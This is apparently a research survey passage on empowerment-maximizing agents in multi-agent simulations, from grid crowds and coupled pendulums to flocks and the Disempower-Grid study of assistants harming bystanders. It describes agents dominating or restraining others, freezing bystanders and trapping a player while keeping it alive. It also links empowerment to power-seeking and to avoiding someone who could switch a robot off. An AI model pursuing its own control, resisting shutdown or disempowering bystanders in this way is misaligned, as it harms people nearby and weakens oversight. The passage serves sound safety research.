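| Response by agent 1 | What changes | Agent 1 (bits) | Agent 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep away | Each agent's effect on the other halves, so the interference variance falls to 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
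| Predict | Agent 1 predicts three quarters of the interference variance | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Restrain | Agent 2 cannot act | 2.00 | 0 |
| Take turns | Each agent acts without interference half the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agent 1 has the most control when it restrains agent 2, but their combined empowerment stays at two bits because agent 1 gains exactly what agent 2 loses. The total is largest when agent 1 keeps away from agent 2, but an agent rewarded only for its own empowerment has no reason to consider agent 2's.

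Agent 1 would also have two bits if it could predict agent 2's actions perfectly. If agent 2 announced each action in advance and kept to it, agent 1 could allow for the effect and would gain nothing more from agent 2's restraint. If both agents did this, each would have two bits. This works because each agent has its own reading, and it would not let two agents each send a full bit through the same lamp.

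Taking turns has no benefit in the table because each agent gets two bits at every other step instead of one bit at every step. It helps when interference is stronger. With an interference of 15, each agent would get only 0.48 bits if they acted at the same time, but would still average one bit if they took turns.

The best response for agent 1 is the one that gives up the least of its own control. By keeping away from agent 2, it loses little control on open ground but a great deal if agent 2 is standing beside the only door. Predicting agent 2 requires a pattern in its behaviour and enough time to learn it. Restraining agent 2 requires strength and lasts only until agent 2 can break free. Coordination requires a common signal and a partner that keeps to the arrangement, so it is most attractive when neither agent can overpower or avoid the other.

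Agent 1's best choice also depends on how long each option takes. Suppose it maximizes discounted empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9, and has no empowerment while it is restraining agent 2 or learning to predict it. Carrying on as before is worth 10 bits in total. Restraining agent 2 is worth more if it takes six steps or fewer, and learning to predict three quarters of the interference is worth more if it takes four or fewer. If both are possible, agent 1 prefers restraint unless it takes at least three steps longer than learning.

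Restraining agent 2 is a poor choice when agent 1 needs its help. Capdepuy and colleagues study a rule under which two agents each choose one of two outcomes. If they agree, that outcome occurs; otherwise, a coin toss decides. An agent has 0.19 bits of empowerment if its partner chooses at random, 0.32 bits if its partner always makes the same choice, as an immobile partner would, and one bit if its partner sees its choice and copies it.

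An agent can also restrict another without using force. In Capdepuy's example, two agents stand outside a bathroom that only one can occupy at a time. Each can move in or out, or stay where it is. When the bathroom is empty, each has one bit of empowerment. The agent that enters first keeps its one bit whatever the other does, and the other has none until the first comes out.

Entering the bathroom does not raise A's empowerment, so A is indifferent if it compares only the scores of the next states. If A expects B to go in, however, it has a reason to get there first. Capdepuy concludes that selfish empowerment maximization leads to competition here, even though the pair is best off when the bathroom is empty. He calls this conflict shared control because it arises from the state of the environment after one agent has acted, and he uses interference for conflict that arises when both act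 at once.

### Avoiding unpredictable agents

In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani tested how another agent's predictability affects an empowerment maximizer. They simulated two discs on a flat surface. At each step, the first disc chose how far to turn, up to 45 degrees either way, and then accelerated. Its sensor measured its own position and velocity. To estimate its four-step empowerment, the researchers simulated 625 sequences of turns ten times each.

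The second disc initially headed towards the first disc's starting area. In one version it turned at random, in another it kept moving in a straight line, and in a third it was fixed in place. Where a collision was possible but not certain, the first disc lost much more empowerment when the second disc turned at random than in either of the other versions.

The researchers then let the first disc choose its turns greedily. In the trajectories they plotted, it avoided the randomly turning disc in all but three cases. When the second disc moved in a straight line, most trajectories ended in collisions. The discs bounced off each other without damage, and the reward did not penalize contact. Salge and colleagues point out that if collisions could break the agent's motors, it would avoid predictable agents as well.

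Contact could even raise empowerment. Discs that started overlapping sprang apart, and the extra speed let them reach more positions. The gain was greater when the first disc could predict the second disc's movements.

An agent's estimate of its own control falls when its model makes outcomes look unpredictable, whether the cause is randomness in the world or an error in the model. The paper on the Three Laws describes a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. When the designers added a "trust" assumption that the player would not choose an action that killed the companion, the companion became less inclined to flee. A robot near a person who can switch it off faces a similar calculation.

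Salge and colleagues suggest that the empowerment horizon may affect whether an agent avoids a stranger. Interacting with an unfamiliar agent lowers empowerment in the short term, but it could raise empowerment later if the agent learns to predict the stranger. They did not test this. An agent with a short horizon could keep avoiding the stranger and so miss the experience it needs to improve its model.

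### When agents' control does not conflict

If A and B each have their own lamp and switch, each has one bit of empowerment whatever the other does. Separate sensors are not enough, as the Gaussian example showed. Each agent's actions must also either leave the other's reading unchanged or change it in a way the other can predict.

Merely seeing something unpredictable does not reduce an agent's control. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained an agent in a grid of four rooms with two objects that moved at random. The agent could see the objects, but they did not affect its movement. It learned to ignore them and reached the same empowerment as it did without them.

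Agents also conflict less when their actions have little effect on each other. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of cells, where each could step left, step right or stay. With two empty cells between them, the agents could together transmit 3.17 bits in one step, the same as two agents in separate worlds. The total fell to 2.92 bits with one empty cell between them, and to 2.50 when they were touching. With a longer empowerment horizon, they would interfere from further apart because each could travel further.

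Another agent's presence sometimes increases an agent's control. In one of Capdepuy's experiments, an agent moves around a ring of six cells without knowing where it starts. Alone, it has zero empowerment, because every sequence of moves is equally likely to end in any cell. A stationary second agent gives it a landmark. If the first agent keeps moving left, it ends up against one side of the second agent, and if it keeps moving right, against the other. It can choose between these results without knowing where it started, so it has at least one bit of empowerment.

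Agents can also prefer the same state. Capdepuy imagines two agents, A and B, beside a well with room for one. An agent that climbs in cannot get out without the other's help, so both do best by staying outside. But if B is already in the well, A has one bit of empowerment, because it can help B out or leave it there. A would have the same amount with B out, because it could then enter the well or stay outside. Maximizing its own empowerment therefore gives A no reason to rescue B. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, two connected pendulums cooperated or formed a dominance hierarchy, depending on their relative strength.

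### When the other agent reacts

The original definition of empowerment fixes action sequences in advance, so it works poorly when other agents react. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that this approach, called open-loop, makes the calculation much simpler because each sequence can be treated as a single action. But as Gregor and colleagues note, a driver who committed to a sequence of actions and ignored the other cars would almost certainly crash.

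In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms while random pushes disturbed its movement. With open-loop sequences of 25 actions, fixed in advance, it could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states (2.2 bits). When it could respond to each push, it could reach 45.9 (5.5 bits). The pushes did not come from another agent, but an agent that moves unpredictably would create the same problem. An open-loop calculation can therefore exaggerate how much control an agent loses near others, and with it the incentive to avoid or restrain them.

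The lamp shows how large the error can be. Suppose each agent can flip its switch once per step for two steps. B decides at random whether to flip in the first step and then leaves its switch alone. If A must choose both actions in advance, the final state of the lamp is random and A has no empowerment. If A can look at the lamp after the first step, A can choose the final state and has one bit of empowerment.

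The usual formula for mutual information would give zero even for an A that looks before acting, because A's actions alone do not reveal the final state of the lamp. Capdepuy uses a different quantity, directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For two actions it is

I(A₁, A₂ → R₂) = I(A₁; R₂) + I(A₂; R₂ | R₁, A₁)

R₁ is the reading after the first action, and R₂ is the final reading. The last term measures the effect of the second action given what the agent has already done and seen, which is one bit in the lamp example. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats directed information as the appropriate starting point for defining empowerment.

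Directed information accounts for the agent's own reactions, but the agent still needs a model of how others will react to it. Shah and colleagues hold the other agents' actions at zero when an agent chooses its next move. This simplifies the calculation but ignores the possibility that another agent will resist, give way or retaliate.

Suppose B switches the lamp back off whenever A turns it on. If we calculate A's empowerment assuming that B does nothing, we still get one bit, but A has no lasting effect on the lamp. If B instead turns on a second lamp whenever A turns on the first, A controls both, but it controls the second only as long as B keeps cooperating.

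## What happens when several agents each maximize their own empowerment

When every agent in a group maximizes its own empowerment, each agent's best move depends on what the others do, so the outcome can't be calculated by considering one agent alone. Researchers have studied such groups almost entirely in simulation. In some groups, one agent came to dominate another or every agent lost control, while in others the agents cooperated.

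### Crowds on a grid

In 2007, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv published *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, a study of agents that share a grid. They found that empowerment is highest at a compromise between the agents' freedom and the constraints they impose on each other.

Capdepuy later explored this compromise with agents that moved at random on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrapped around. The agents sensed how many others were nearby. Their empowerment peaked at intermediate densities, because there was little to sense on a nearly empty grid and they could barely move on a crowded one.

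He then placed 50 agents on a grid of the same size and searched for the arrangement that gave them the most empowerment. Each agent could stay put or move in one of four directions, and could sense whether another agent stood on each of its four sides. The search produced a checkerboard, in which each of an agent's five actions leads to a different sensor reading. Every agent therefore has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of empowerment, the most that five actions can give.

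The experimenter found the checkerboard through a search, and selfish agents might never have found it themselves. Capdepuy therefore ran a larger simulation of 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid, in which each agent moved to whichever neighbouring position would give it the most empowerment. He compared these agents with a group whose members all followed one rule, chosen because it gave the group high empowerment.

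| How the agents behaved | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Moved at random | 0.40 |
| Each maximized its own empowerment | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| All followed a rule chosen for the group | 1.38 |

The selfish agents formed a wide range of patterns, from dense clusters to even spacing, but achieved at most about a fifth of the group rule's improvement. According to Capdepuy, they fell short because an agent moving to a better position can restrict its neighbours' movement. In the dense clusters, many agents could hardly move.

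Selfishness may not explain the whole shortfall. The agents looked only one step ahead, and they judged positions by statistics from the previous round of ten million moves, so the crowd had already rearranged itself by the time they acted.

### Games with competing and shared interests

Capdepuy also studied pairs of agents in environments small enough for him to search for Nash equilibria. One environment has two states, with agent A having most of the control in one and agent B in the other. Both agents see the current state, and each chooses between two actions that affect the probability of each next state.

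Suppose the environment is in A's favoured state. If B picks one action, A can set the chance of staying there to 20% or 80%. If B picks the other, A can set it only to 30% or 70%. The first action assists A by making A's choice matter more, and the second obstructs A by making it matter less. Obstructing A also helps B, because the environment is then more likely to move to B's favoured state when A tries to stay. When the environment is in B's favoured state, A can assist or obstruct B in the same way.

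Capdepuy's transition probabilities give these average empowerments, in bits:

| | B assists | B obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| A assists | A 0.14, B 0.14 | A 0.05, B 0.17 |
| A obstructs | A 0.17, B 0.05 | A 0.06, B 0.06 |

Each agent does better by obstructing, whatever the other does. But if both obstruct, each has less than half of what it would have had if they had assisted each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual obstruction was the only equilibrium Capdepuy found.

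Conflict redistributes control between the agents, but it also reduces the total. Their combined empowerment falls from 0.29 bits when both assist to 0.13 bits when both obstruct. He describes the game as close to zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains roughly what the other loses. That description fits the struggle over which state the environment is in, but not the drop in total empowerment.

In another game, both agents have high empowerment in the same state and low empowerment in the other. Capdepuy found four equilibria, in which the two agents had equal empowerment of 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 or 0.50 bits. The most either agent could have was 0.50 bits. The agents' interests did not conflict, but they could still get stuck at 0.16 bits, because escaping required both to change their behaviour.

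In the most elaborate game, two agents climb a mountain with levels numbered 0 to 5. An agent at the top can descend to any lower level, so it has the most options. An agent climbing alone succeeds 10% of the time and falls one level 30% of the time. With help from an agent just above, the chance of success rises to 70%. The best plan is to take turns, with one agent climbing a level and then helping the other up.

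There were too many possible behaviours to check them all for equilibria, so Capdepuy used a random search. When he improved the agents' behaviour alternately, each for its own empowerment, the search kept cycling. Two typical results were 0.66 and 1.10 bits per agent. When he improved both agents' behaviour together for their combined empowerment, the search usually reached 1.55 bits per agent, and the agents coordinated heavily.

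The selfish agents therefore missed an arrangement that would have been better for both. Capdepuy suggests that one-step empowerment may cover too short a horizon to capture the future benefit of helping a partner. The search method may also have caused the failure, and he did not test longer horizons to find out.

Small details of what agents can do can determine whether they conflict at all. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of cells and found that they interfered with each other at close range only if they could stand still. When the agents could only step left or right, each kept its full one bit of empowerment even when they were touching. Where agents do interfere, the researchers expected empowerment maximizers to coordinate or move apart. Their model covers only one step and two agents that see everything, so it does not show how agents would come to coordinate.

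### How each agent finds its best response

Capdepuy's games have a few states and actions. In 2026, Shah and colleagues extended the approach to agents that move continuously, whose possible behaviours can't all be listed. They use a method called iterative water-filling to work out how each agent should respond to interference from the others.

An agent usually has several independent ways to influence its sensor, such as pushing early or pushing late, and a limited amount of strength to divide among them. Water-filling gives the division that carries the most information. If direction i has noise Nᵢ, measured relative to how strongly the agent's actions affect that direction, the agent assigns it a strength of

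pᵢ = max(0, μ − Nᵢ)

The level μ is set so that the strengths add up to the agent's total budget. The name comes from picturing the budget as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor is the noise. The low parts fill first, and any parts above the surface get nothing.

For example, suppose an agent has a budget of 4 and two directions with noise of 1 and 3. The water level is 4, so the agent assigns 3 to the quieter direction and 1 to the noisier one, which gives it 1.21 bits of empowerment. Now a neighbour adds interference of 7 to the quieter direction. The agent's empowerment would fall to 0.44 bits if it kept the same division, but it can get 0.61 bits by putting its whole budget into the other direction.

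This response changes the interference that the neighbour faces, so the neighbour must also recalculate. The full procedure repeats the following steps at every moment of the simulation:

1. Predict what would happen if nobody acted, and how small pushes by each agent would change every agent's sensor reading at the end of the empowerment horizon.
2. Take the agents in turn. For each one, add the interference from all the others to its ordinary noise and use water-filling to find its best distribution of actions.
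3. Go round again until the distributions stop changing, which happens at the Nash equilibrium.
4. Calculate each agent's empowerment and move each agent in the direction that increases it.

Under certain conditions, the rounds lead to the same equilibrium from any starting point. The computation grows with the square of the number of agents, but most pairs in a large group hardly affect each other. In the flock that Shah and colleagues simulated, agents in the nearest range of distances influenced each other about 700 times as much, on average, as agents in the next range.

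The equilibrium applies only to the hypothetical actions used to define empowerment. In step 4, each agent still chooses its actual move as if the others will do nothing, so more strategic agents might behave differently.

### Two pendulums joined at the tips

In Shah and colleagues' simplest test, two agents each control a pendulum by applying torque, a turning force, at its hinge. The pendulums are side by side, and an elastic tendon joins their tips, so moving one affects the other. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle, and the empowerment horizon is 1.3 seconds. An agent controlling a lone pendulum has the same reason to hold it upright as an agent balancing the pole on the cart.

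The researchers varied the maximum torque of each agent and recorded which pendulums ended within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker pendulum. When the two were closer in strength, both could get upright together. In other cases neither did. No agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5, in the simulation's units, got upright by pursuing its own empowerment.

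Both agents had high empowerment when they stood upright together, but each generally had less than a dominant agent had when only it stood upright. An agent strong enough to dominate would lose empowerment by sharing, so the weaker agent's position depends on being strong enough to avoid domination.

This is the clearest simulated example of domination by an agent whose reward includes nothing about other agents. Shah and colleagues do not separate two possible explanations for it. The strong agent might rise because being upright is useful in itself, and hold its neighbour down only because the tendon connects them. It might also move in a way that reduces the neighbour's ability to interfere, since its empowerment score includes that interference. Researchers could test this by removing the interference from the strong agent's score and checking whether the weaker pendulum fared any better.

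The researchers then changed the right-hand agent's objective so that it maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent remained selfish, and the bodies and tendon stayed the same. The left-hand agent now reached the upright position over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it had been too weak to rise when both agents were selfish. Giving the right-hand agent more torque now made the left-hand agent more likely to succeed, whereas a strong right-hand agent had been an obstacle when it was selfish.

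### A flock that splits into two streams

To study a larger group, Shah and colleagues used a version of the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking from 1995. Each of 125 agents moves at constant speed across a surface whose edges wrap around, and the model turns each agent towards the headings of its neighbours. The researchers also let each agent speed up or slow down its turning. Each agent senses only its own heading.

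They measured alignment with an order parameter, the length of the average of all the agents' directions. It is 1 when all agents move the same way and 0 when their directions cancel out.

With the ordinary flocking rule alone, the order parameter rose towards 1. Average empowerment fell steadily as it did, because an agent in an aligned flock has little independent control over its direction. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment remained much higher.

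The agents began with random headings, formed temporary strands and then settled into a band that wrapped around the surface. Within the band they divided into two streams moving in opposite directions, so the order parameter was near 0 even though neighbours in the same stream were closely aligned.

A likely reason is that neighbours moving in opposite directions exert opposing pulls on an agent's heading, which partly cancel and leave it freer to turn. Shah and colleagues describe the pattern as a way for agents to keep their empowerment high without scattering or agreeing on a direction. No agent dominated the flock. The agents resisted the group's influence in an organized way, although they had no common goal and did not communicate.

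### Agents that count what they might see

A closely related objective has produced the opposite result. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), agents that try to keep many future views available gather into a single flock and move in the same direction.

The main simulation has 50 disc-shaped agents on an unlimited flat surface. At each step an agent can continue straight at one of three speeds, or turn 15 degrees left or right. Its field of view is divided into 40 equal segments. Each segment registers 1 if other agents fill more than half of it and 0 otherwise, and these 40 values make up the agent's visual state.

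The agent looks four steps ahead and assumes everyone else will continue straight. For each of its five possible moves, it lists the positions it could reach afterwards and counts the different visual states it would see from them. It then chooses the move with the highest count. The count excludes positions that would involve a collision and any positions that follow from them.

The resulting flock had an order parameter of about 0.98. Its agents also stayed close together and collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a comparison case, although the reward had no term for alignment, closeness or collisions. According to the paper, a highly ordered flock gives each agent the greatest variety of possible future views, because nearby agents can easily rearrange their relative positions.

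The flock formed only under some conditions. With a horizon shorter than four steps, agents drifted away more and more often. If they started too far apart or faced in too many directions, they could not foresee the benefits of a single flock and split into smaller groups. Too few visual segments left the agents unable to distinguish enough scenes, while too many made every scene unique, so the count no longer favoured any move.

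Much of the contrast with Shah and colleagues' flock comes from the sensors. If an agent's sensor reports its own heading, being far from all the others is ideal, because no neighbour affects its direction. But if the sensor reports only the other agents in view, isolation is the worst case, because the agent sees an empty scene whatever it does and so has only one possible future.

Shah and colleagues also highlight the choice of sensor when they compare the two results, but the comparison is not a controlled test. A built-in force pulls their agents towards their neighbours' headings, while the visual agents exert no forces on each other. The surfaces, available moves and methods of calculation also differ. Running both sensors in the same flock would show how much of the difference in results the sensor causes.

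Other work also suggests that this family of objectives has no single typical outcome. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Devereux et al., 2023) simulates agents that turn so as to maximize the entropy of their future paths through environmental states. Some groups aligned, some remained disordered and some formed rotating clusters. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) compares empowerment with several other drives that might explain why groups often settle near the boundary between order and disorder.

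### Game characters built to take control away

In the experiments so far, any loss of control by others was a side effect. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made it the aim. They wanted computer-controlled opponents for video games that could adapt to new levels and abilities without new instructions, and they used a method called coupled empowerment minimization. The character's default score for an action was

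0.5 × (its own empowerment) − 0.5 × (the player's empowerment) + 0.1 × (transfer empowerment)

Transfer empowerment, the capacity from the character's actions to the player's sensors, keeps the character close enough to affect the player. All three quantities used a three-step horizon. The researchers also made injured characters' actions fail more often, so that an injury lowered empowerment immediately.

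In one level, a wall with a gap at each end divided an arena into two halves. With a long-range weapon and the default score, the character stayed in its own half and shot the player only if the player entered it. When the researchers doubled the weight against the player's empowerment and put little or no weight on the character's own, the character chased the player through a gap.

Another level was a platform surrounded by lava. A character that could only move approached the player and blocked its way. When the character could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and then blocked every route back. The researchers next gave it the ability to heal the player, which they thought an unlikely tool for an opponent. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just before death, leaving it with too little health to return to the platform.

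The character heals the player because of how it is scored. A dead player has no empowerment, which the score rewards, but the character can influence a living player, and this influence raises its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die. An agent that values its own control may therefore have a reason to keep another agent alive and helpless.

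In a third level, the character stepped on floor triggers that fired remote turrets at the player, choosing the trigger that matched the player's position. At full health, it eventually left the triggers to attack directly, but at half health it stayed back.

Guckelsberger and colleagues present these as qualitative demonstrations. They chose the scenarios, controlled the player themselves and did not report how often each behaviour occurred. The character assumed that the player chose every action with equal probability, so it did not expect the player to avoid danger. The demonstrations are still useful for comparison with the pendulums because, in them, an agent whose score directly rewards another's loss seeks out the other agent, blocks its escape and uses whatever tools are available.

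### Empowerment as a bonus for teamwork

Empowerment can also help agents work together, depending on what it measures. Agents that train as a team often learn to rely on their partners' habits and stop paying attention to what the partners do, so the team fails if a partner changes its behaviour. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent this by adding a social empowerment bonus to the team's shared task reward.

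They tested two bonuses. One, a variant of transfer empowerment, measures how much an agent's action could affect a partner's next *action*, instead of the partner's sensor. It is high only if the partner would respond to a change in the agent's action. The other, joint empowerment, is the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state of the world. It is low when agents get in each other's way.

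Both bonuses measure potential influence, so an agent can settle on the best action for the task and still earn the bonus, as long as its partner would have reacted to a different action.

In a communication task, one agent could see a target and had to guide another agent to it by sending symbols. The harder version had six possible targets, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the moving agent could not see. In a navigation task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told who should go where. In a driving task, three simulated cars had to share a road. The baseline was MADDPG, a standard method for training a team, without either bonus.

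| Task and measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, easy version: target reached | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Communication, hard version: target reached | 40.5% | 61.1% |
| Navigation: success | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Navigation: collisions | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Driving at junctions: collisions | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Driving among obstacles: collisions | 31.9% | 12.4% |

The communication experiments used the transfer bonus and the others used the joint bonus. The bonus made no real difference in the easy task but helped considerably when the agents had to respond closely to each other. In the driving task, cars with the bonus gave way earlier and left others room to merge.

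These agents share a task reward and a joint measure of empowerment, rather than each maximizing its own empowerment. An agent that traps a partner therefore also loses the options that partner would have contributed. van der Heiden and colleagues did not test the agents with unfamiliar partners, which would have been the most direct way to check whether they had learned to react. They suggest that agents in competitive settings could be trained to minimize their opponents' empowerment, as the game character does.

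### When agents dominated and when they cooperated

In the pendulum experiment, one agent dominated the other when it was much stronger. The two were also closely connected and neither could leave, but only their strengths varied. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about the effect of strength, while the role of the connection is supported only by theory. A longer or looser tendon might allow a weak agent to rise beside a strong one.

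Equal strength prevented domination but did not ensure cooperation. The agents in Capdepuy's competitive game were perfectly matched, but obstructed each other until both had little control. His cooperative game differed because the same state was best for both agents. The two upright pendulums cooperated in a similar sense. Neither agent was trying to help the other, but each could reach a good position without preventing the other from doing so.

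Even then, agents sometimes needed foresight or luck to reach the better outcome. Capdepuy's climbers did not reliably discover that helping would benefit them, and the visual agents formed separate groups when a single flock was beyond their planning horizon. Agents that learn from long experience might do better, but none of these experiments trained selfish empowerment maximizers together. The selfish agents calculated their moves from a model of the world or from collected statistics, and the only agents that learned by trial and error shared a reward.

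The effort needed to hold a position may matter too. A dominant pendulum's score does not fall as it uses more effort, so the score gives it no incentive to let go. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes experiments in which limited resources make otherwise stable behaviour unsustainable. It also proposes experiments in which many connected agents each have their own intrinsic reward. Combining the two would show whether an agent keeps restraining another when doing so uses up resources it needs.

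The flock's behavior changed most when Shah and colleagues changed whose empowerment the agents maximized. In a final version, one of the 100 agents was a leader that still maximized its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximized the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 aligned with each other, giving up their own freedom of direction, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

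## How empowering one person can disempower a bystander

A designer can reward an agent for someone else's empowerment instead of its own, as Shah and colleagues did when they made one pendulum help the other upright. Such an assistant seeks control for itself only where that helps the person it serves. But that person shares rooms, roads and doorways with other people, who get in the way. The assistant then has a reason to restrain those people for that person's benefit, just as a selfish agent might for its own.

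### The case for empowering someone else

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay on making highly capable AI safe, Jacob Cannell argues for AI that empowers people. The argument starts from the idea behind instrumental power-seeking, that control helps with most long-term goals. An AI that gave people more control would therefore serve them without a detailed model of their values, which are hard to learn and likely to change. Cannell thinks a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design, differing mainly in whose empowerment they maximized.

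Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested whether an assistant could help in this way without knowing a person's goal. In their simulated grid, heavy blocks trapped a person, and the assistant could move them. The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's destination from their movements.

When the person was trapped in the centre of the grid, goal inference succeeded in every trial if the assistant had a list of two candidate goals that included the true one. It succeeded in 55% of trials if the true goal was missing from the list. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, and the person waited beside it until time ran out. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time without a list, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 under goal inference when the list included the true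 goal.

### A third person in the grid

Du and colleagues' grid contained nobody else whom the assistant could obstruct. The researchers who built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds, added a second person. The assistant serves one person, the user, and the other is a bystander. Bystander disempowerment is the fall in the bystander's empowerment under a trained assistant, compared with a reference assistant. Write π for the trained assistant's policy, π₀ for the reference assistant's policy, and J_B for the bystander's average empowerment. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

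J_B(π) < J_B(π₀)

The researchers also prove a theorem about when this happens. It concerns the actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Call this set of actions H, and let h(a) be the number of bits the bystander loses as a result of action a. For a single decision, the condition comes down to

Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)] × h(a) > G, summing over the actions a in H

The difference π(a) − π₀(a) is how much more often the trained assistant chooses a. G is the bystander's net gain from all the other differences between the two assistants' choices. If the left side is larger, the bystander ends up with less empowerment.

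For example, suppose the bystander loses one bit whenever the assistant takes a certain harmful action. The reference assistant takes it 20% of the time and the trained assistant 70% of the time, so the bystander's expected loss from this action is 0.5 bits greater with the trained assistant. If the trained assistant's other choices give the bystander 0.2 bits, the net loss is 0.3 bits. If they give the bystander 0.6 bits, the bystander is not disempowered.

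It is harder to explain why training would make an assistant choose harmful actions more often. One reason is that the reward has no term for the bystander. Any gain for the user therefore outweighs any loss for the bystander, and if a harmful action and a harmless one help the user equally, the assistant has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Another reason is interference. In the earlier Gaussian example, agent 1 would gain just as much if an assistant restrained agent 2 on its behalf.

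### How often it happened

The Disempower-Grid paper first appeared in November 2025 under a different title, and its main examples were hand-designed layouts. The latest version reports tests on 100 computer-generated layouts, each five cells by five, for each of four sets of assistant abilities. Some assistants had a body and could move only adjacent boxes, either by pushing alone or by pushing and pulling. Others had no body and could move any box on the grid, and in one setting the assistant could also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

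The user and the bystander each had a goal to reach, and neither's reward depended on the other's. The assistant learned by trial and error over 1.25 million steps, split into 50-step episodes. The assistant used for comparison acted at random.

With the empowerment objective, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56% and 31% of layouts in the three settings without freezing, and in 27% of layouts in the setting with freezing. With goal inference, the rates were 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%, in the same order. With 100 layouts per setting, the first two differences, of six and five percentage points, could well be chance, but the other two are too large for that.

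Rewarding the user's empowerment therefore often harmed bystanders, but no more often than helping the user towards a goal. The results are evidence against the idea that an assistant is safe for others because it has no particular goal, but they do not show that empowerment is the more dangerous objective.

### How the assistant did it

One of the hand-designed layouts shows the simplest way for an assistant to disempower a bystander. The user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. To free the user, the assistant pushes a box to the right, where it blocks the bystander's way out. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without touching the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to.

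When the researchers allowed the assistant only to push, it could no longer undo such a move. It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore reduce its usefulness more than it reduces the harm it causes.

An assistant can also leave a bystander less room to move without trapping them, for instance by moving boxes from around the user to cells near the bystander. Or it can help the user while leaving an already trapped bystander where they are. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved one of the boxes.

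The assistant can disempower a bystander most directly by freezing them. In a hand-designed layout that allowed freezing, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment froze the bystander increasingly often as training went on. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

Even so, in the computer-generated layouts with freezing, the empowerment objective led to disempowerment much less often than goal inference did, probably because freezing is useful to it in fewer situations. A goal-inference assistant can benefit from freezing anyone who might cross the user's route at any point in the episode. The empowerment calculation covers only the next three steps, so freezing helps only if the bystander could soon affect where the user ends up. A frozen person can also block a passage, which can lower the user's empowerment. Researchers could test this explanation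 by lengthening the empowerment horizon and checking whether the assistant freezes people more often.

### What the rates depend on

The rates apply to a particular kind of layout. The program that generated the layouts looked for a starting cell with few free neighbours, put the user there and boxed them in. It then kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route and rejected any layout in which the bystander could not reach their goal. The user therefore always had a lot to gain from the assistant, while the bystander started with an open route that could be blocked. An assistant might do less harm in layouts where the user starts out free.

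The grids were also very small. With only 25 cells for walls, boxes and people, a box that the assistant moves out of one person's way is likely to end up near the other person. The researchers note in the first version of the paper that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. Homes and offices have many bottlenecks, but most also have other routes.

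Both people followed fixed rules for planning a route to their goals. They could go around a box in their way, but they did not learn to keep clear of the assistant or ask it to put the box back. Real bystanders would do such things, which might reduce the harm. Resisting might also make it worse, because it interferes more with the user and gives the assistant a stronger reason to restrain the bystander.

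The empowerment estimate was simpler than the standard definition. It measured how much a person's first move revealed about their position three steps later, if everyone moved at random after that. It also assumed that the person was equally likely to choose each available first move, whereas the standard definition uses the probabilities that make the measure largest. Someone who can plan a route around a box has more control than this estimate captures, so it may overstate how much control they lose.

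Whether a trained assistant counts as disempowering a bystander can depend on the reference assistant, even if the trained assistant's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a bystander starts in the closed two-by-two room from the first grid example, with 2.00 bits of empowerment, and would have 3.70 bits on open floor. If a random assistant opens the room in one episode out of five, the bystander averages 2.34 bits. A trained assistant that never touches the room leaves the bystander with 2.00 bits, so it counts as disempowering them by 0.34 bits, even though they have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

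Comparing a harmful assistant with a random one can also make it look helpful. Suppose the bystander starts on open floor and the random assistant has a one in five chance of shutting them in, which leaves them with an average of 3.36 bits. A trained assistant with a one in ten chance of shutting them in leaves them with an average of 3.53 bits. It seems to empower the bystander, but they would have had 3.70 bits with no assistant. The reported rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm compared with having no assistant.

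### Counting the bystander as well

The Disempower-Grid researchers tried an obvious remedy, rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment scores. Unlike van der Heiden and colleagues' joint bonus, this method scores each person separately.

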